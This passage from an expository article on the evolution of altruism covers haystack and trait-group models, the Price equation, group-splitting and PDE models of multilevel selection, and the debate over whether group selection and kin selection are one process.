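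Longer isolation raises relatedness further. Each generation is a random sample of the genes in the one before, so by chance some of the four founding copies disappear and the remaining mice become more alike. Taylor and Wilson calculated *R* for stacks of constant size with no mating before dispersal:

| Generations in the stack | 20 breeding mice | 50 breeding mice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
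| 10 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

In stacks that keep growing, chance has little effect after the first few generations. With broods of six, *R* stays near 0.56 however long the stack lasts.

The table assumes that selection is too weak to disturb these random changes. Taylor and Wilson note that with strong selection, as in Maynard Smith's model, selfish genes would take over mixed stacks long before generation 80. Their calculation is therefore as extreme a case as his. They also note that altruism depends on stacks differing in output. If every stack fills to the same maximum, an altruistic act cannot increase the number of mice that leave, and it could be favoured only if all the mice in the stack were genetically identical.

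Later versions also removed the artificial assumption that some groups stay free of selfish members. Cooper and Wallace (2001), in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, observed that Wilson's altruists still owed their success to such groups, which a single mutation or migrant would spoil. They simulated randomly formed groups with mutation, so that no group stayed purely altruistic for good. Altruism could still survive, depending on group size, the ratio of benefit to cost and the number of generations in isolation. When grouping and dispersal repeated many times, altruists and selfish individuals could coexist indefinitely. Only the haystack model with complete takeover needs groups made up entirely of altruists, though popular accounts often claim that group selection in general does.

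### Trait-groups

Wilson had already shown in a 1975 paper, reprinted in his doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Group Selection* (1976), that the long isolation was unnecessary for some traits. He argued that most plants and animals move widely at only one stage of life. A caterpillar stays on one or a few plants, but as a butterfly it crosses whole fields. The population that interbreeds is therefore large, while feeding, competition and predation happen in much smaller areas. Wilson called the individuals in such an area a trait-group, because a trait such as a warning call affects only them. After one round of interaction, the groups dissolve, all the individuals mix, and new groups form.

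In the model, each individual with the trait changes its own fitness by *d* and the fitness of every other member of its group by *r*. In the public-goods game with ten members, contributing 1 unit to create 5 gives *d* = −0.5 and *r* = +0.5. In a group of four with the same cost and benefit, each member's share is 1.25, so *d* = +0.25 and *r* = +1.25. Whether the trait spreads depends on how the two types are distributed among groups of *N* members:

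| Distribution of types | The trait spreads if | Groups of ten | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same mix in every group | d > r | no | no |
| Random | d > 0 | no | yes |
| Only one type in each group | d + (N − 1)r > 0 | yes | yes |

The first row is the case *R* = 0 and the last is *R* = 1. Wilson saw the traditional ideas of individual and group selection as these two extremes and thought most natural populations fell between them.

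When individuals join groups at random, a contributor and a free-rider have, on average, the same number of contributors among their companions. They therefore receive the same help from others, and the only difference between them is the effect of the contributor's act on itself.

Groups can differ more than they would by chance, even when individuals don't choose their companions. Wilson imagined females that arrive at a plant at random and each lay *e* eggs, after which the larvae mix freely. He simplified the genetics so that all of one female's larvae are the same type. An altruistic act then spreads if *d* + (*e* − 1)*r* > 0, where *d* is its effect on the altruist's fitness and *r* is its effect on each companion's. With ten eggs per female, a larva can give up almost nine times the benefit that each companion receives, because the benefit to its nine siblings offsets the loss. The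 benefit to other females' larvae makes no difference, because those larvae are a random sample of the population.

Hamilton reached the same result for random groups in 1975, using the Price equation. Razib Khan goes through the steps in *Innate social aptitudes of man*, which has the same title as Hamilton's paper. In Hamilton's model, an altruist gives up *c* units of fitness and adds *b* units to the combined fitness of the other members of its group. If groups form at random, mean fitness times the change in *p*, the frequency of altruists, equals −*cp*(1 − *p*). This doesn't depend on *b*, so altruism declines however large the benefit is. Hamilton then let individuals group with their own type more often than they would by chance, and wrote *F* for the resulting correlation between two members of a group. In that case, altruism spreads if *b*/*c* is greater than 1/*F*.

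### The condition bR > c

The public-goods game leads to a similar condition in a few steps. If *X* is the share of cooperators in a group, the contributions there give each member *bX* units. An individual's fitness is therefore

w = w₀ − cx + bX

where *w*₀ is fitness without any cooperation and *x* is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a free-rider. Averaging over the group gives *W* = *w*₀ + (*b* − *c*)*X*.

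The Price equation needs two covariances. Between groups, each extra unit of *X* raises average fitness by *b* − *c*, so the covariance is (*b* − *c*) times the variance between groups. Within groups, being a cooperator lowers fitness by *c*, so the covariance is −*c* times the average variance within groups. The total variance of *x* is *p*(1 − *p*). A share *R* of it lies between groups and a share 1 − *R* within them, which gives

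w̄ Δp = p(1 − p) × [(b − c)R − c(1 − R)]

The two terms with *cR* cancel, leaving

Δp = p(1 − p)(bR − c) / w̄

Cooperators increase if *bR* > *c*. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, *R* must exceed 1/5, the same threshold as earlier. For groups A and B, where *R* = 0.36, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.8 / 12, or 0.0167, as before.

Random groups of ten do not differ enough for cooperation to spread. When *n* individuals join a group independently, the variance of the group's share of cooperators is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so *R* is 1/*n*. For groups of ten, *R* is 0.1 and *bR* − *c* is −0.5. If the offspring of groups A and B mix and form new groups of ten at random, the share of cooperators falls from 0.517 to about 0.506 in the next generation. If all the new groups were exactly alike, it would fall to 0.496. The drop is smaller with random groups because sampling leaves some difference between them.

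*R* in this condition counts the actor as a member of its own group, since the actor receives a share of its own contribution. If all the benefit goes to others, as in Hamilton's model, (*nR* − 1)/(*n* − 1) replaces *R*. This quantity is Hamilton's *F*. Cooper and Wallace derive an equivalent condition from the variance in the number of altruists per group. In random groups, *R* = 1/*n* and *F* is zero, so no benefit, however large, can make up for the cost.

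### Weak altruism

In random groups of four, *R* is 0.25 and *bR* − *c* is +0.25. Cooperators increase because a contributor gets back 1.25 units for the 1 it contributes. If half the population cooperates, their share grows by 0.005 in a generation. In larger random groups, *b* has to be proportionally larger. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, state the general rule that the group must multiply each contribution by more than the number of its members.

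This is weak altruism, a term that Wilson introduced along with its opposite, strong altruism. Biologists disagree about whether weak altruism counts as altruism.

The case for calling this group selection rests on comparing members of the same group. In a group of four, a cooperator still leaves one offspring fewer than each free-rider. When half the population cooperates, selection within groups contributes −0.188 to the Price equation and selection between groups contributes +0.250. The trait loses in every mixed group but spreads overall because groups with more cooperators produce more offspring, which is the effect group selection was supposed to have.

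Critics compare the cooperator's fitness with what it would have been if it had not contributed. The biologist Leonard Nunney proposed this comparison as a mutation test, which *Prebiotic replicase evolution in a surface-bound metabolic system* applies to self-copying molecules. In the group of four, a free-rider that starts contributing gains 0.25, so contributing serves its own interest, though its companions benefit more. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* classes such weak altruism as altruism in multilevel selection theory but not in kin selection theory, which requires altruism to reduce the actor's own fitness.

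The second comparison is the better test of sacrifice, and it matches the definition of altruism given at the start. A model in which weak altruism spreads through random groups therefore does not explain why a meerkat would risk its life on guard. The first comparison still matters, because if each group produced a fixed number of offspring, the contributor's gain of 0.25 would not help it. Every companion gains 1.25 and would take a larger share of the total.

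Wilson conceded in his thesis that random grouping could produce only weak altruism. He thought the argument over altruism had distracted biologists from asking whether populations maximise their collective fitness, by selfish or unselfish means. This view is reasonable for someone interested in how groups perform, but costly self-sacrifice still needs an explanation other than random grouping.

### Strong altruism in random groups

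Hamilton's proof that strong altruism cannot spread through random groups assumes that offspring are copies of one parent. Fontanari and Santos instead modelled groups in which two different members must mate to produce each offspring, which inherits either parent's behaviour with equal probability.

The effect is clearest in groups of two. A cooperator and a free-rider who share a group can mate only with each other, so there is no selection within the group: on average half their offspring are cooperators, however unequal the parents' fitness. Pairs of cooperators still produce more offspring than pairs of free-riders, and cooperation spreads whenever its total benefit exceeds the fitness that cooperators lose by cooperating.

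In larger groups the rule only weakens selection within the group, and the benefits have to be very large. Suppose each cooperator in a group of four gives up a tenth of its normal fitness. Rare cooperators can spread only if the group multiplies that contribution by more than 29.4, which means each cooperator adds almost three times an individual's normal fitness to its companions' total. If the cost is more than a fifth of normal fitness, rare cooperators cannot spread, however large the multiplier. Fontanari and Santos suggest that viruses infecting the same cell, or early molecules that made enzymes, might have had benefits this large.

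Another exception relies on neighbouring genes. Santos and Szathmáry (2008), in *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism*, simulated 240 individuals in random groups of four. Groups did better if their members differed at many other genes. An altruistic gene close to some of these on the chromosome could persist because it was inherited along with useful combinations of them. Without such neighbours, the gene lasted 16 generations on average, and it was introduced more than 250,000 times without ever taking over. With 64 neighbours, at an intermediate degree of linkage, it took over in about 6 of every 10,000 introductions. Altruism was still at a disadvantage, since a gene with no effect on fitness would take over in about 500 of every 10,000 from the same starting frequency of 5%.

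### What maintains differences between groups

All these models depend on how much groups differ when their members interact. Complete mixing removes the differences built up in the previous round, leaving only those that arise by chance when new groups are founded. These chance differences shrink quickly as groups get larger. With ten random founders *R* starts at 0.1, and with a hundred at 0.01, so a cooperator would have to create more than 100 times what it gives up. For this reason biologists have often assumed, as *The efficacy of group selection is increased by coexistence dynamics within groups* (2012) notes, that selection between groups matters only when groups are very small.

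The number of founders matters more than the number of members at the time of the altruistic act. Suppose four random founders reproduce by copying themselves until their group has 400 members, and only then play the public-goods game with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. A contributor gets back only 5/400 of a unit, so contributing is strong altruism. But about a quarter of the group descends from each founder. *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (2014) calculates relatedness, *R*, in haystack models as the chance that two members share a founder. Here *R* is still about 0.25, so *bR* is still greater than *c*. A randomly founded group can therefore become, over a few generations, a group of relatives in which strong altruism can spread. Santos and Szathmáry make this point against claims that random groups alone can favour strong altruism. The groups in the models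 behind those claims lasted several generations, so altruists came to live among their own descendants.

Growth inside the group also gives free-riders time to spread. *The efficacy of group selection is increased by coexistence dynamics within groups* examines cases where selection inside groups leads to a stable mixture of types instead of eliminating cooperators. As the title indicates, this coexistence makes selection between groups more effective.

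Most of these models take the size of founding groups as given. *The Concurrent Evolution of Cooperation and the Population Structures that Support it* (Powers, Penn and Watson, 2011) lets it evolve. Each individual carries one gene for cooperation or selfishness and another for the number of founders it prefers in its group. Cooperation does better in small groups, so the cooperative gene and the gene for small groups come to occur together more often. Individuals that prefer small groups then benefit from more cooperative companions, so their preference spreads too. A population can therefore evolve from large, mostly selfish groups towards small, cooperative ones. This requires that a slightly smaller group already favour cooperation somewhat more, which happens under a much wider range of conditions when selection within groups maintains a mixture of cooperative and selfish individuals.

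Two models of self-copying molecules on a mineral surface show that faster mixing can affect weak and strong altruists differently. In the first, molecules are weak altruists because they help to run a shared metabolism that also supplies them. In the second, some molecules are strong altruists because they are better at copying their neighbours. *Prebiotic replicase evolution in a surface-bound metabolic system* reports that when the molecules moved faster, the first system survived and the second collapsed. The strong altruists depended on staying near others of their kind. Groups that reproduce by splitting, without a stage at which everyone mixes, can pass the differences between them on to the groups they found.

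## Models in which groups split and replace one another

In the haystack and trait-group models, every group dissolves at the end of a round. Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak removed that stage in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006). In their model, groups grow, split in two and displace other groups, so a group can leave daughter groups that resemble it.

### Groups that split when they are full

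The population consists of *m* groups with at most *n* members each. Every member is either a cooperator or a defector, the usual term in game theory for a free-rider. Group members play a game in pairs. A cooperator loses an amount *c* and gives its partner a benefit *b*, while a defector loses and gives nothing. An individual's payoff is its average over games with all the other members of its group.

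The symbol *b* now means only the benefit that goes to others. On this scale, the public-goods game has a *b*/*c* of 9 (4.5 divided by 0.5) instead of 5.

Traulsen, Shoresh and Nowak (2008), in *Analytical Results for Individual and Group Selection of Any Intensity*, describe each time step as follows:

1. One individual from the whole population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness. Fitness is 1 − *w* + *w* × payoff, where *w* sets how strongly the game affects reproduction.
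2. The offspring joins its parent's group.
3. If the group now has more than *n* members, it splits with probability *q*. Its members go at random into two daughter groups, and a random group elsewhere disappears, which keeps the number of groups at *m*.
4. If the overfull group does not split, a random member of it dies.

Only individuals have payoffs in this model, and no rule rewards a group for cooperating. Groups of cooperators split more often because their members reproduce faster and so fill the group sooner.

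### Two takeovers

Suppose a single cooperator appears by mutation in a population of defectors. If *q* is very small, any mixed group becomes uniform long before it splits. For cooperators to replace all the defectors, the first cooperator's descendants must take over their own group, and that group's descendants must then take over the population. The chance that both happen is the product of the two chances.

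In the first takeover, the cooperator's fitness is lower than a defector's by *w*[*c* + *b*/(*n* − 1)], however many cooperators the group contains. Cooperating lowers its payoff by *c*, and it loses another *b*/(*n* − 1) because it has one fewer cooperator among its companions than a defector in the same group.

A mutant with no effect on fitness takes over a group of *n* with probability 1/*n*. In this kind of model, a small constant disadvantage *s* multiplies that probability by roughly 1 − *s*(*n* − 1)/2. The chance that one cooperator takes over its group is then

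φ ≈ (1/n) × [1 − (w/2)(b + (n − 1)c)]

In the second takeover the cooperators have the advantage. Every member of an all-cooperator group has a payoff of *b* − *c* and every member of an all-defector group has 0. The same reasoning, with *m* groups in place of *n* individuals and an advantage in place of a disadvantage, gives

Φ ≈ (1/m) × [1 + (w/2)(m − 1)(b − c)]

Multiplying the two and dropping the tiny term in *w*² leaves

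ρ ≈ (1/nm) × {1 + (w/2)[(m − 1)(b − c) − b − (n − 1)c]}

A mutant with no effect would take over the whole population with probability 1/*nm*. Selection favours the cooperator if its chance is higher than that, which requires the square bracket to be positive, or (*m* − 2)*b* > (*m* + *n* − 2)*c*. Dividing by (*m* − 2)*c* gives Traulsen and Nowak's condition:

b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2)

With many groups this is close to 1 + *n*/*m*. For ten groups of ten, the full condition requires a ratio above 2.25 and the approximation a ratio above 2. Cooperators do best with many small groups. The ratio must exceed 1.10 for a hundred groups of ten and 13.5 for ten groups of a hundred. With two groups no benefit is large enough, because the single contest between groups cannot make up for the loss inside one group.

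"Favours" has a modest meaning here. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1, *w* = 0.01 and ten groups of ten, the cooperator takes over its group with probability 0.0941 instead of 0.1, and its group takes over the population with probability 0.1092 instead of 0.1. The product is 0.0103, against 0.01 for a mutant with no effect. Nearly 99% of such cooperators still leave no descendants in the end. (Kin selection theory can produce the same threshold, using relatedness within and between groups.)

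### Migration, strong selection and frequent splitting

The derivation assumes that nobody changes groups. Traulsen and Nowak also let some offspring move to another group at random. If *z* is the average number of migrants that leave a group during its lifetime, the condition becomes approximately

b/c > 1 + z + n/m

For ten groups of ten, one migrant per group lifetime therefore raises the threshold from about 2 to about 3, and five migrants raise it to about 7. A defector that enters a group of cooperators is more likely to take it over than a cooperator that enters a group of defectors, so migration tends to reduce the number of cooperator groups.

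Conditional behaviour can reduce this effect. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) considers altruists that stop contributing when too few others take part. An altruist that lands among free-riders therefore soon stops helping them.

Strong selection needs a different definition of fitness, because 1 − *w* + *w* × payoff can become negative. Traulsen and colleagues replaced it with an exponential function, e raised to the power β × payoff, which stays positive for any strength of selection β. The ratio of the cooperators' chance of taking over to the defectors' chance is then exactly

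exp{β[(m − 2)(b − c) − nc]}

A lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators under the same condition as before, *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/(*m* − 2), at any strength of selection. The earlier comparison was between cooperators and a neutral mutant. With the same ten groups of ten, *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and β = 1, a lone cooperator takes over about 4 times in a million, and a lone defector about once in 100 million. If mutations in both directions are equally common and very rare, the population spends more than 99% of its time fully cooperative. But if the population starts with defectors, it may be an extremely long time before a cooperator first takes over.

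When groups split often, they split before they become uniform, so the product of the two takeover probabilities no longer applies. Simulations by Traulsen and colleagues showed that frequent splitting helps cooperators. One reason is that recently split groups are smaller. The other is that when a mixed group divides at random, one daughter group may by chance receive mostly cooperators, which then do not have to outcompete every defector in the parent group.

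In *Multilevel selection in multitype populations*, de Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen (2026) extended the splitting model from two types to many, using groups to represent animal hosts and individuals to represent the microbes living in them. They simulated at most 120 individuals drawn from 1,000 types, with random payoffs for every pairing. They then classified the pairs of types that met inside groups by what would happen if only those two were present: one type eliminates the other, both persist, or whichever is more common wins. Dividing the population into groups made the last kind of pair more frequent and lasting coexistence rarer.

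A likely reason is that the growth rate of a group filled by one type depends on how well that type does among its own kind. In the payoff table, types that did well among their own kind also had more pairings in which the more common type wins. All the simulations used the same random table, so the size of the effect may be specific to that table.

### Competition between neighbouring groups

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, a new group can displace any other group. Real groups more often displace their neighbours. The neighbours of a cooperative group may well descend from it, in which case the group mostly replaces other cooperators. Biologists had already described this "cancellation effect" for individuals that compete with nearby relatives. In *The cancellation effect at the group level*, Akdeniz and van Veelen showed that it also weakens selection between groups.

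They placed *m* groups of *n* individuals in a ring. In each period, one individual reproduces inside its group with probability *p*, or one group copies itself with probability *q*. Otherwise, two individuals in neighbouring groups swap places. A cooperator's chance of reproducing falls as *c* rises, and a group's chance of being copied rises with *b* times its share of cooperators. In the global version, the copy can replace any group in the ring. In the local version, it nearly always replaces a group next to its parent.

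With weak selection and many groups, their conditions for cooperation can be rewritten with the relatedness *R* that counts an individual as a member of its own group:

- Global competition: b/c > (p/q) × (1 − R) / (nR)
- Local competition: b/c > (p/q) × (1 − R) / (n(R − r₁))

Here *r*₁ is the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. Under local competition, only the part of *R* that a group does not share with its neighbours helps cooperators. If *R* is 0.5 and *r*₁ is 0.25, the local threshold is twice the global one. The actual gap is somewhat smaller because *R* is higher when groups replace their neighbours. Akdeniz and van Veelen proved that the local threshold is still always higher than the global one when there are more than three groups.

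The gap is widest at intermediate rates of migration. When migration is extremely common, neighbouring groups are no more alike than distant ones. When it is extremely rare, nearly every group is uniform, and the population changes only where a group of cooperators borders a group of defectors, because replacing cooperators with other cooperators leaves their share of the population the same.

In field research, biologists often estimate *R* from genetic data, as the statistic F<sub>ST</sub>, and use it to calculate how large a benefit altruism would need. This calculation assumes global competition, so it overstates how favourable conditions are to altruism where groups compete mainly with their neighbours.

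Cooperation can survive local competition, because the outcome also depends on which neighbour a new group replaces. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, simulated a ring of 1,000 groups with about 100 members each. Cooperation was at a disadvantage both within groups, where free-riders did better, and between groups, which played a similar game with their neighbours. A group's payoff was 2.5 times the average level of cooperation in its two neighbours, minus its own level.

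A border between fully cooperative groups on the left and fully uncooperative ones on the right illustrates the result:

| | Inner cooperative group | Cooperative group at the border | Uncooperative group at the border | Inner uncooperative group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

Under the first rule, groups with high payoffs split more often, and one daughter group replaces a random neighbour. Cooperative groups away from the border with uncooperative groups have the highest payoffs, but they only replace one another. At the border, the uncooperative group has a higher payoff than its cooperative neighbour, so it replaces that neighbour more often than the reverse, and cooperation declines. In the simulations, cooperation disappeared under this rule even without selection within groups.

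If every group is equally likely to split, and the daughter group replaces whichever neighbour has the lower payoff, cooperation spreads. The cooperative group at the border has a cooperative neighbour with a payoff of 1.5 and an uncooperative one with 1.25, so its daughter replaces the uncooperative one. The uncooperative group at the border has a cooperative neighbour with a payoff of 0.25 and an uncooperative one with 0, so its daughter also replaces the uncooperative one. The border therefore moves to the right.

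In the simulations, cooperation persisted under this second rule, and also when a failing group was replaced by its best-performing neighbour, as long as selection inside groups was not too strong. On a square grid of 2,500 groups, with the benefit raised from 2.5 to 4.5, the average level of cooperation settled at 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.51 when selection inside groups was twice as strong. Cooperation persisted only if the neighbour was chosen by its payoff, whether or not the splitting group was also chosen that way.

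### Equations for very many groups

When groups are large and very numerous, a smooth distribution can replace the list of individual groups. Shishi Luo introduced a model of this kind in *A unifying framework reveals key properties of multilevel selection* (2014), and Luo and Jonathan Mattingly later analysed its equation. In their version, free-riders had a fixed advantage inside groups. From 2019 onwards, Daniel Cooney and co-authors let the rates depend on games played in each group.

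Let *X* be the share of cooperators in a group, as in the Price equation, and let *f*(*X*) be the density of groups with that share. The equation is

∂f/∂t = ∂/∂X [X(1 − X) s(X) f] + λ f [G(X) − Ḡ]

The term with *s*(*X*), the payoff advantage of defectors over cooperators, moves every mixed group towards fewer cooperators. In the other term, *G*(*X*) is the rate at which a group copies itself and Ḡ is the average rate over all groups. Groups that copy themselves faster than average become more common, and λ sets the strength of this competition relative to selection inside groups.

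The groups made up almost entirely of cooperators decide the outcome. Take those with less than 1% defectors, and suppose that at the start every composition is equally common. Defectors multiply inside these groups at the rate *s*(1), so groups leave the range at that rate too. The groups that remain gain on the others at the rate λ[*G*(1) − Ḡ]. If defectors had taken over everywhere else, Ḡ would equal *G*(0), and cooperative groups could still increase if

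λ > s(1) / [G(1) − G(0)]

Cooney and Mori proved in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021) that cooperation persists when between-group competition is stronger than a threshold, and that defectors take over when it is weaker. The threshold is higher if groups with very few defectors are scarcer at the start.

In the game with cost *c* and benefit *b*, defectors have an advantage of *c* in a large group. If a group copies itself at a rate equal to its average payoff, (*b* − *c*)*X*, cooperation persists when *b*/*c* > 1 + 1/λ. This condition has the same form as Traulsen and Nowak's approximation, with 1/λ in place of *n*/*m*. For *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, λ must be above 0.5.

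In the long run, the nearly pure groups neither vanish nor take over, so their gain and loss must balance. This gives the average rate at which groups copy themselves:

Ḡ = G(1) − s(1)/λ

In the example, half of all individuals cooperate when λ = 1 and 95% when λ = 10. As λ grows, Ḡ approaches but cannot exceed *G*(1), the rate of an all-cooperator group.

That limit is harmless when all-cooperator groups do best, but in some games a mixture does better. Suppose two paired cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0 each, and in a mixed pair the defector earns 5 and the cooperator −1. If a fraction *X* of a group cooperates, its average payoff is 4*X* − 3*X*², which peaks at 4/3 when two-thirds of the members cooperate and falls to 1 when all of them do. Yet with extremely strong competition between groups, the population settles at an average payoff of 1 with only one-third of its members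 cooperating, because groups with that share of cooperators also earn 1.

The reason is that groups in this model copy themselves exactly, and a group's share of cooperators can only fall. Groups with two-thirds cooperators soon fall below that share, and only groups with more cooperators can replace them. These replacements ultimately descend from groups made up almost entirely of cooperators. If the population's average payoff stayed above 1, those nearly pure groups would copy themselves more slowly than average and eventually run out. Cooney and co-authors call this limit the shadow of lower-level selection. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (2022), by Cooney, Levin, Mori and Plotkin, extends it to the population's average payoff over long periods. The argument assumes that mixed groups never regain cooperators, so the limit may not hold in populations where mutation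 or migration returns cooperators to them.

The payoff of all-cooperator groups still seems to limit the average payoff when groups compete directly. In *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, Alexiou and Cooney (2024) modelled contests between pairs of groups. Each group's chance of winning depended on the make-up of both, and the winner replaced the loser with a copy of itself. They proved that defectors take over when such contests are weak. In their numerical solutions, the limit appeared to hold even with extremely strong competition, though they did not prove this in general.

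They also found that in games where a lone defector does worse than the cooperators around it, any amount of competition between groups leads to full cooperation. The threshold formula gives the same result, because *s*(1) is negative in such games. Punishment, or any other arrangement within groups, therefore helps most if it reduces the advantage of the first few defectors in a cooperative group. Cooney studied one such arrangement, in which cooperators give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors, in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (2024).

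### Colonies that form by themselves

All these models have groups built in. Hermsen (2022), in *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, instead simulated individuals that only move at random, reproduce and die. Each inherits a level of altruism, which occasionally mutates. An individual with a level of 0.05 reproduces 5% more slowly and raises the reproduction rate of others nearby. Crowding lowers everyone's rate. Both effects fade with distance, but in the standard runs the effect of crowding reached four times as far as that of altruism. Individuals in these runs moved only a short way in a lifetime.

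Every individual began as a complete defector. As altruism evolved, the population gathered into dense colonies that formed a hexagonal pattern, with nearly empty space between them. Altruism within a colony eventually declined as defectors spread, and the colony died out. A neighbouring colony then grew into the gap and split in two, and both halves inherited its level of altruism.

Hermsen used software to track the colonies in a one-dimensional version and to separate selection within them from selection between them. Selection within colonies favoured defectors, but more altruistic colonies lasted longer and split more often. Altruism therefore persisted in the population, even though it could not last indefinitely in any single colony.

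Hermsen's mathematical analysis predicted that colonies would form only where competition reached clearly farther than altruism and individuals moved little. The simulations matched this prediction, and altruism evolved only under those conditions. Altruism makes a dense patch denser because its members help one another, while competition thins out the surroundings. Long-range competition also avoids the cancellation effect, since altruists can help their neighbours at the expense of individuals farther away.

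Part of this result depends on how the effects fade with distance. Hermsen used a bell-shaped curve for both effects. Clifton, Dodson and Cooney (2026), in *Kernel-dependent pattern formation in a population model with nonlocal facilitation and competition*, compared several curves in a one-dimensional equation based on his model. With curves that fade gradually, patterns mostly formed under the conditions he had found. With a flat curve, which counts everyone within a fixed distance equally and nobody beyond it, patterns could form even when competition had the shorter reach. Clustering also allowed populations to survive death rates that would have wiped out evenly spread ones. Clifton and colleagues held the level of altruism constant, so they did not test whether altruism would evolve in the additional cases where clusters form.

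## Is group selection the same process as kin selection?

In the splitting model, groups of cooperators replace groups of defectors, which looks like group selection. Kin selection could explain the result equally well, because each group of cooperators descends from a single cooperator and so its members are close relatives. Since Hamilton's 1975 paper, biologists have argued over whether group selection and kin selection are separate processes or two descriptions of the same process.

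### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 Hamilton proposed that an altruistic behaviour spreads if

rb > c

Here *c* is the number of offspring the actor gives up, *b* is the number the recipients gain, and *r* is the recipients' relatedness to the actor. Unlike the *R* used for the public-goods game, *r* excludes the actor's relatedness to itself.

The difference *rb* − *c* is the behaviour's effect on the actor's inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness adds the actor's effect on its own reproduction to its effects on others' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. It leaves out extra help that the actor receives from relatives. For example, a young bird that helps at its parents' nest may later have helpers of its own. Wild and West (2026) explain in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that the additional offspring produced with this help count towards the later helpers' inclusive fitness. Crediting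 them to the first bird as well would count them twice.

Groups A and B from the public-goods game show how this relates to selection within and between groups. A contributor lost 0.5 on balance and gave the other nine members 4.5 between them, and relatedness to those nine was 0.29. So *rb* is 1.3 and *c* is 0.5. Multiplying each by the variance of the trait, 0.25, gives a second way to divide the change in the Price equation:

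| Division | Part against cooperation | Part for cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within groups and between groups | −0.160 | +0.360 | 0.200 |
| Effect on self and effect on relatives | −0.125 | +0.325 | 0.200 |

The totals agree because both are the covariance between fitness and the trait. The philosopher Jonathan Birch and the computer scientist James Marshall explain the equivalence this way. In *Queller's 'Separation Condition' Explained and Defended* (2014), they note that the two divisions always give the same direction of selection when both track genes.

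The parts of the two divisions do not match, though, and can even differ in sign. For weak altruism in random groups of four, the group division gave −0.188 within groups and +0.250 between them. In the kin division, the whole change, +0.063, comes from the contributor's effect on itself, because *r* is 0 in random groups. Biologists who disagree about weak altruism therefore agree on how fast it spreads but not on which division identifies the cause.

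### The splitting model as kin selection

Traulsen and Nowak doubted that kin selection methods could produce their threshold. Those methods usually identify evolutionarily stable strategies, which do not determine the outcome in a finite population. Lehmann, Keller, West and Roze (2007) addressed this doubt in *Group selection and kin selection: Two concepts but one process*, using a version of kin selection theory for finite populations.

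They asked how a slight increase in helping changes a mutant's chance of taking over. That chance is again the product of the probabilities of two takeovers, so the effect of helping has two parts.

Within a group, only the effect of helping on the helper's own fitness matters, and it is negative. Between groups, an individual's success also depends on how much its group helps on average, and this effect is weighted by relatedness. If splitting and migration are rare, all members of a group descend from one ancestor by the time either occurs, so relatedness is 1. The within-group and between-group effects add up to an inclusive fitness effect, which is positive exactly when Traulsen and Nowak's condition holds.

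Even with a relatedness of 1, the benefit must exceed the cost by some margin, because the first helper must still take over its own group, where it is at a disadvantage.

Lehmann and colleagues then changed the life cycle. In their second model, all adults reproduce at the same time and die, groups with more offspring found more daughter groups, and a small share of individuals migrate. Relatedness is now below 1. With 100 groups of ten and a migration rate of 0.1%, it is about 0.89, and *b*/*c* must exceed 1/0.89, or about 1.12. The general threshold is again 1 + *n*/*m*, plus a term for migration.

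Helping succeeds in both models because a successful group displaces a random group elsewhere, so it mostly replaces non-relatives. This avoids the cancellation effect, which can remove the entire benefit of helping when individuals compete locally and all adults die each generation.

The derivation answers Traulsen and Nowak's mathematical challenge, but the claim that there is only one process also depends on the definition of kin selection. Lehmann and colleagues use the term whenever individuals interact with others who share a more recent common ancestor with them than random members of the population do. Under that definition, any group that grows from a few founders is a group of kin. A biologist who uses the term only for families could accept every equation in the paper and still call the process group selection.

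### The 2010 dispute over insect workers

The argument became much more heated in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness theory in *Nature*. Their test case was eusociality, the way of life of ants, termites and some bees and wasps, in which workers give up reproduction to help others reproduce. E. O. Wilson had once been one of the theory's main proponents (Woodford 2019, *Evaluating inclusive fitness*). One of the critical replies, published in 2011, had 137 signatories.

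Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", while the signatories called inclusive fitness "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". Both statements are defensible because the two sides defined costs and benefits differently.

Researchers also disagreed on a biological question, whether relatedness matters for eusociality. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, re-examined the 2010 model and defended the importance of relatedness. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, replied that Liao and colleagues had distorted the original argument and modelled hypothetical situations with no bearing on real insects.

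This disagreement turned out to be smaller than it looked. In *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) summarised their opponents' clarified view that if relatedness is high and constant, other factors determine which species become eusocial. They replied that this follows directly from Hamilton's rule, because when *r* is fixed, only *b* and *c* can make a difference. They still concluded that the 2010 model neither refuted kin selection nor offered new insights.

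### When benefits do not simply add up

The mathematical dispute concerns cases in which the effect of helping depends on what the partner does. In an example from van Veelen's published exchange with his reviewers, individuals meet in pairs, each starting with a fitness of 1. A cooperator loses 1 and gives its partner 1. If both cooperate, each gains an extra 1, perhaps because two animals can bring down prey that one cannot.

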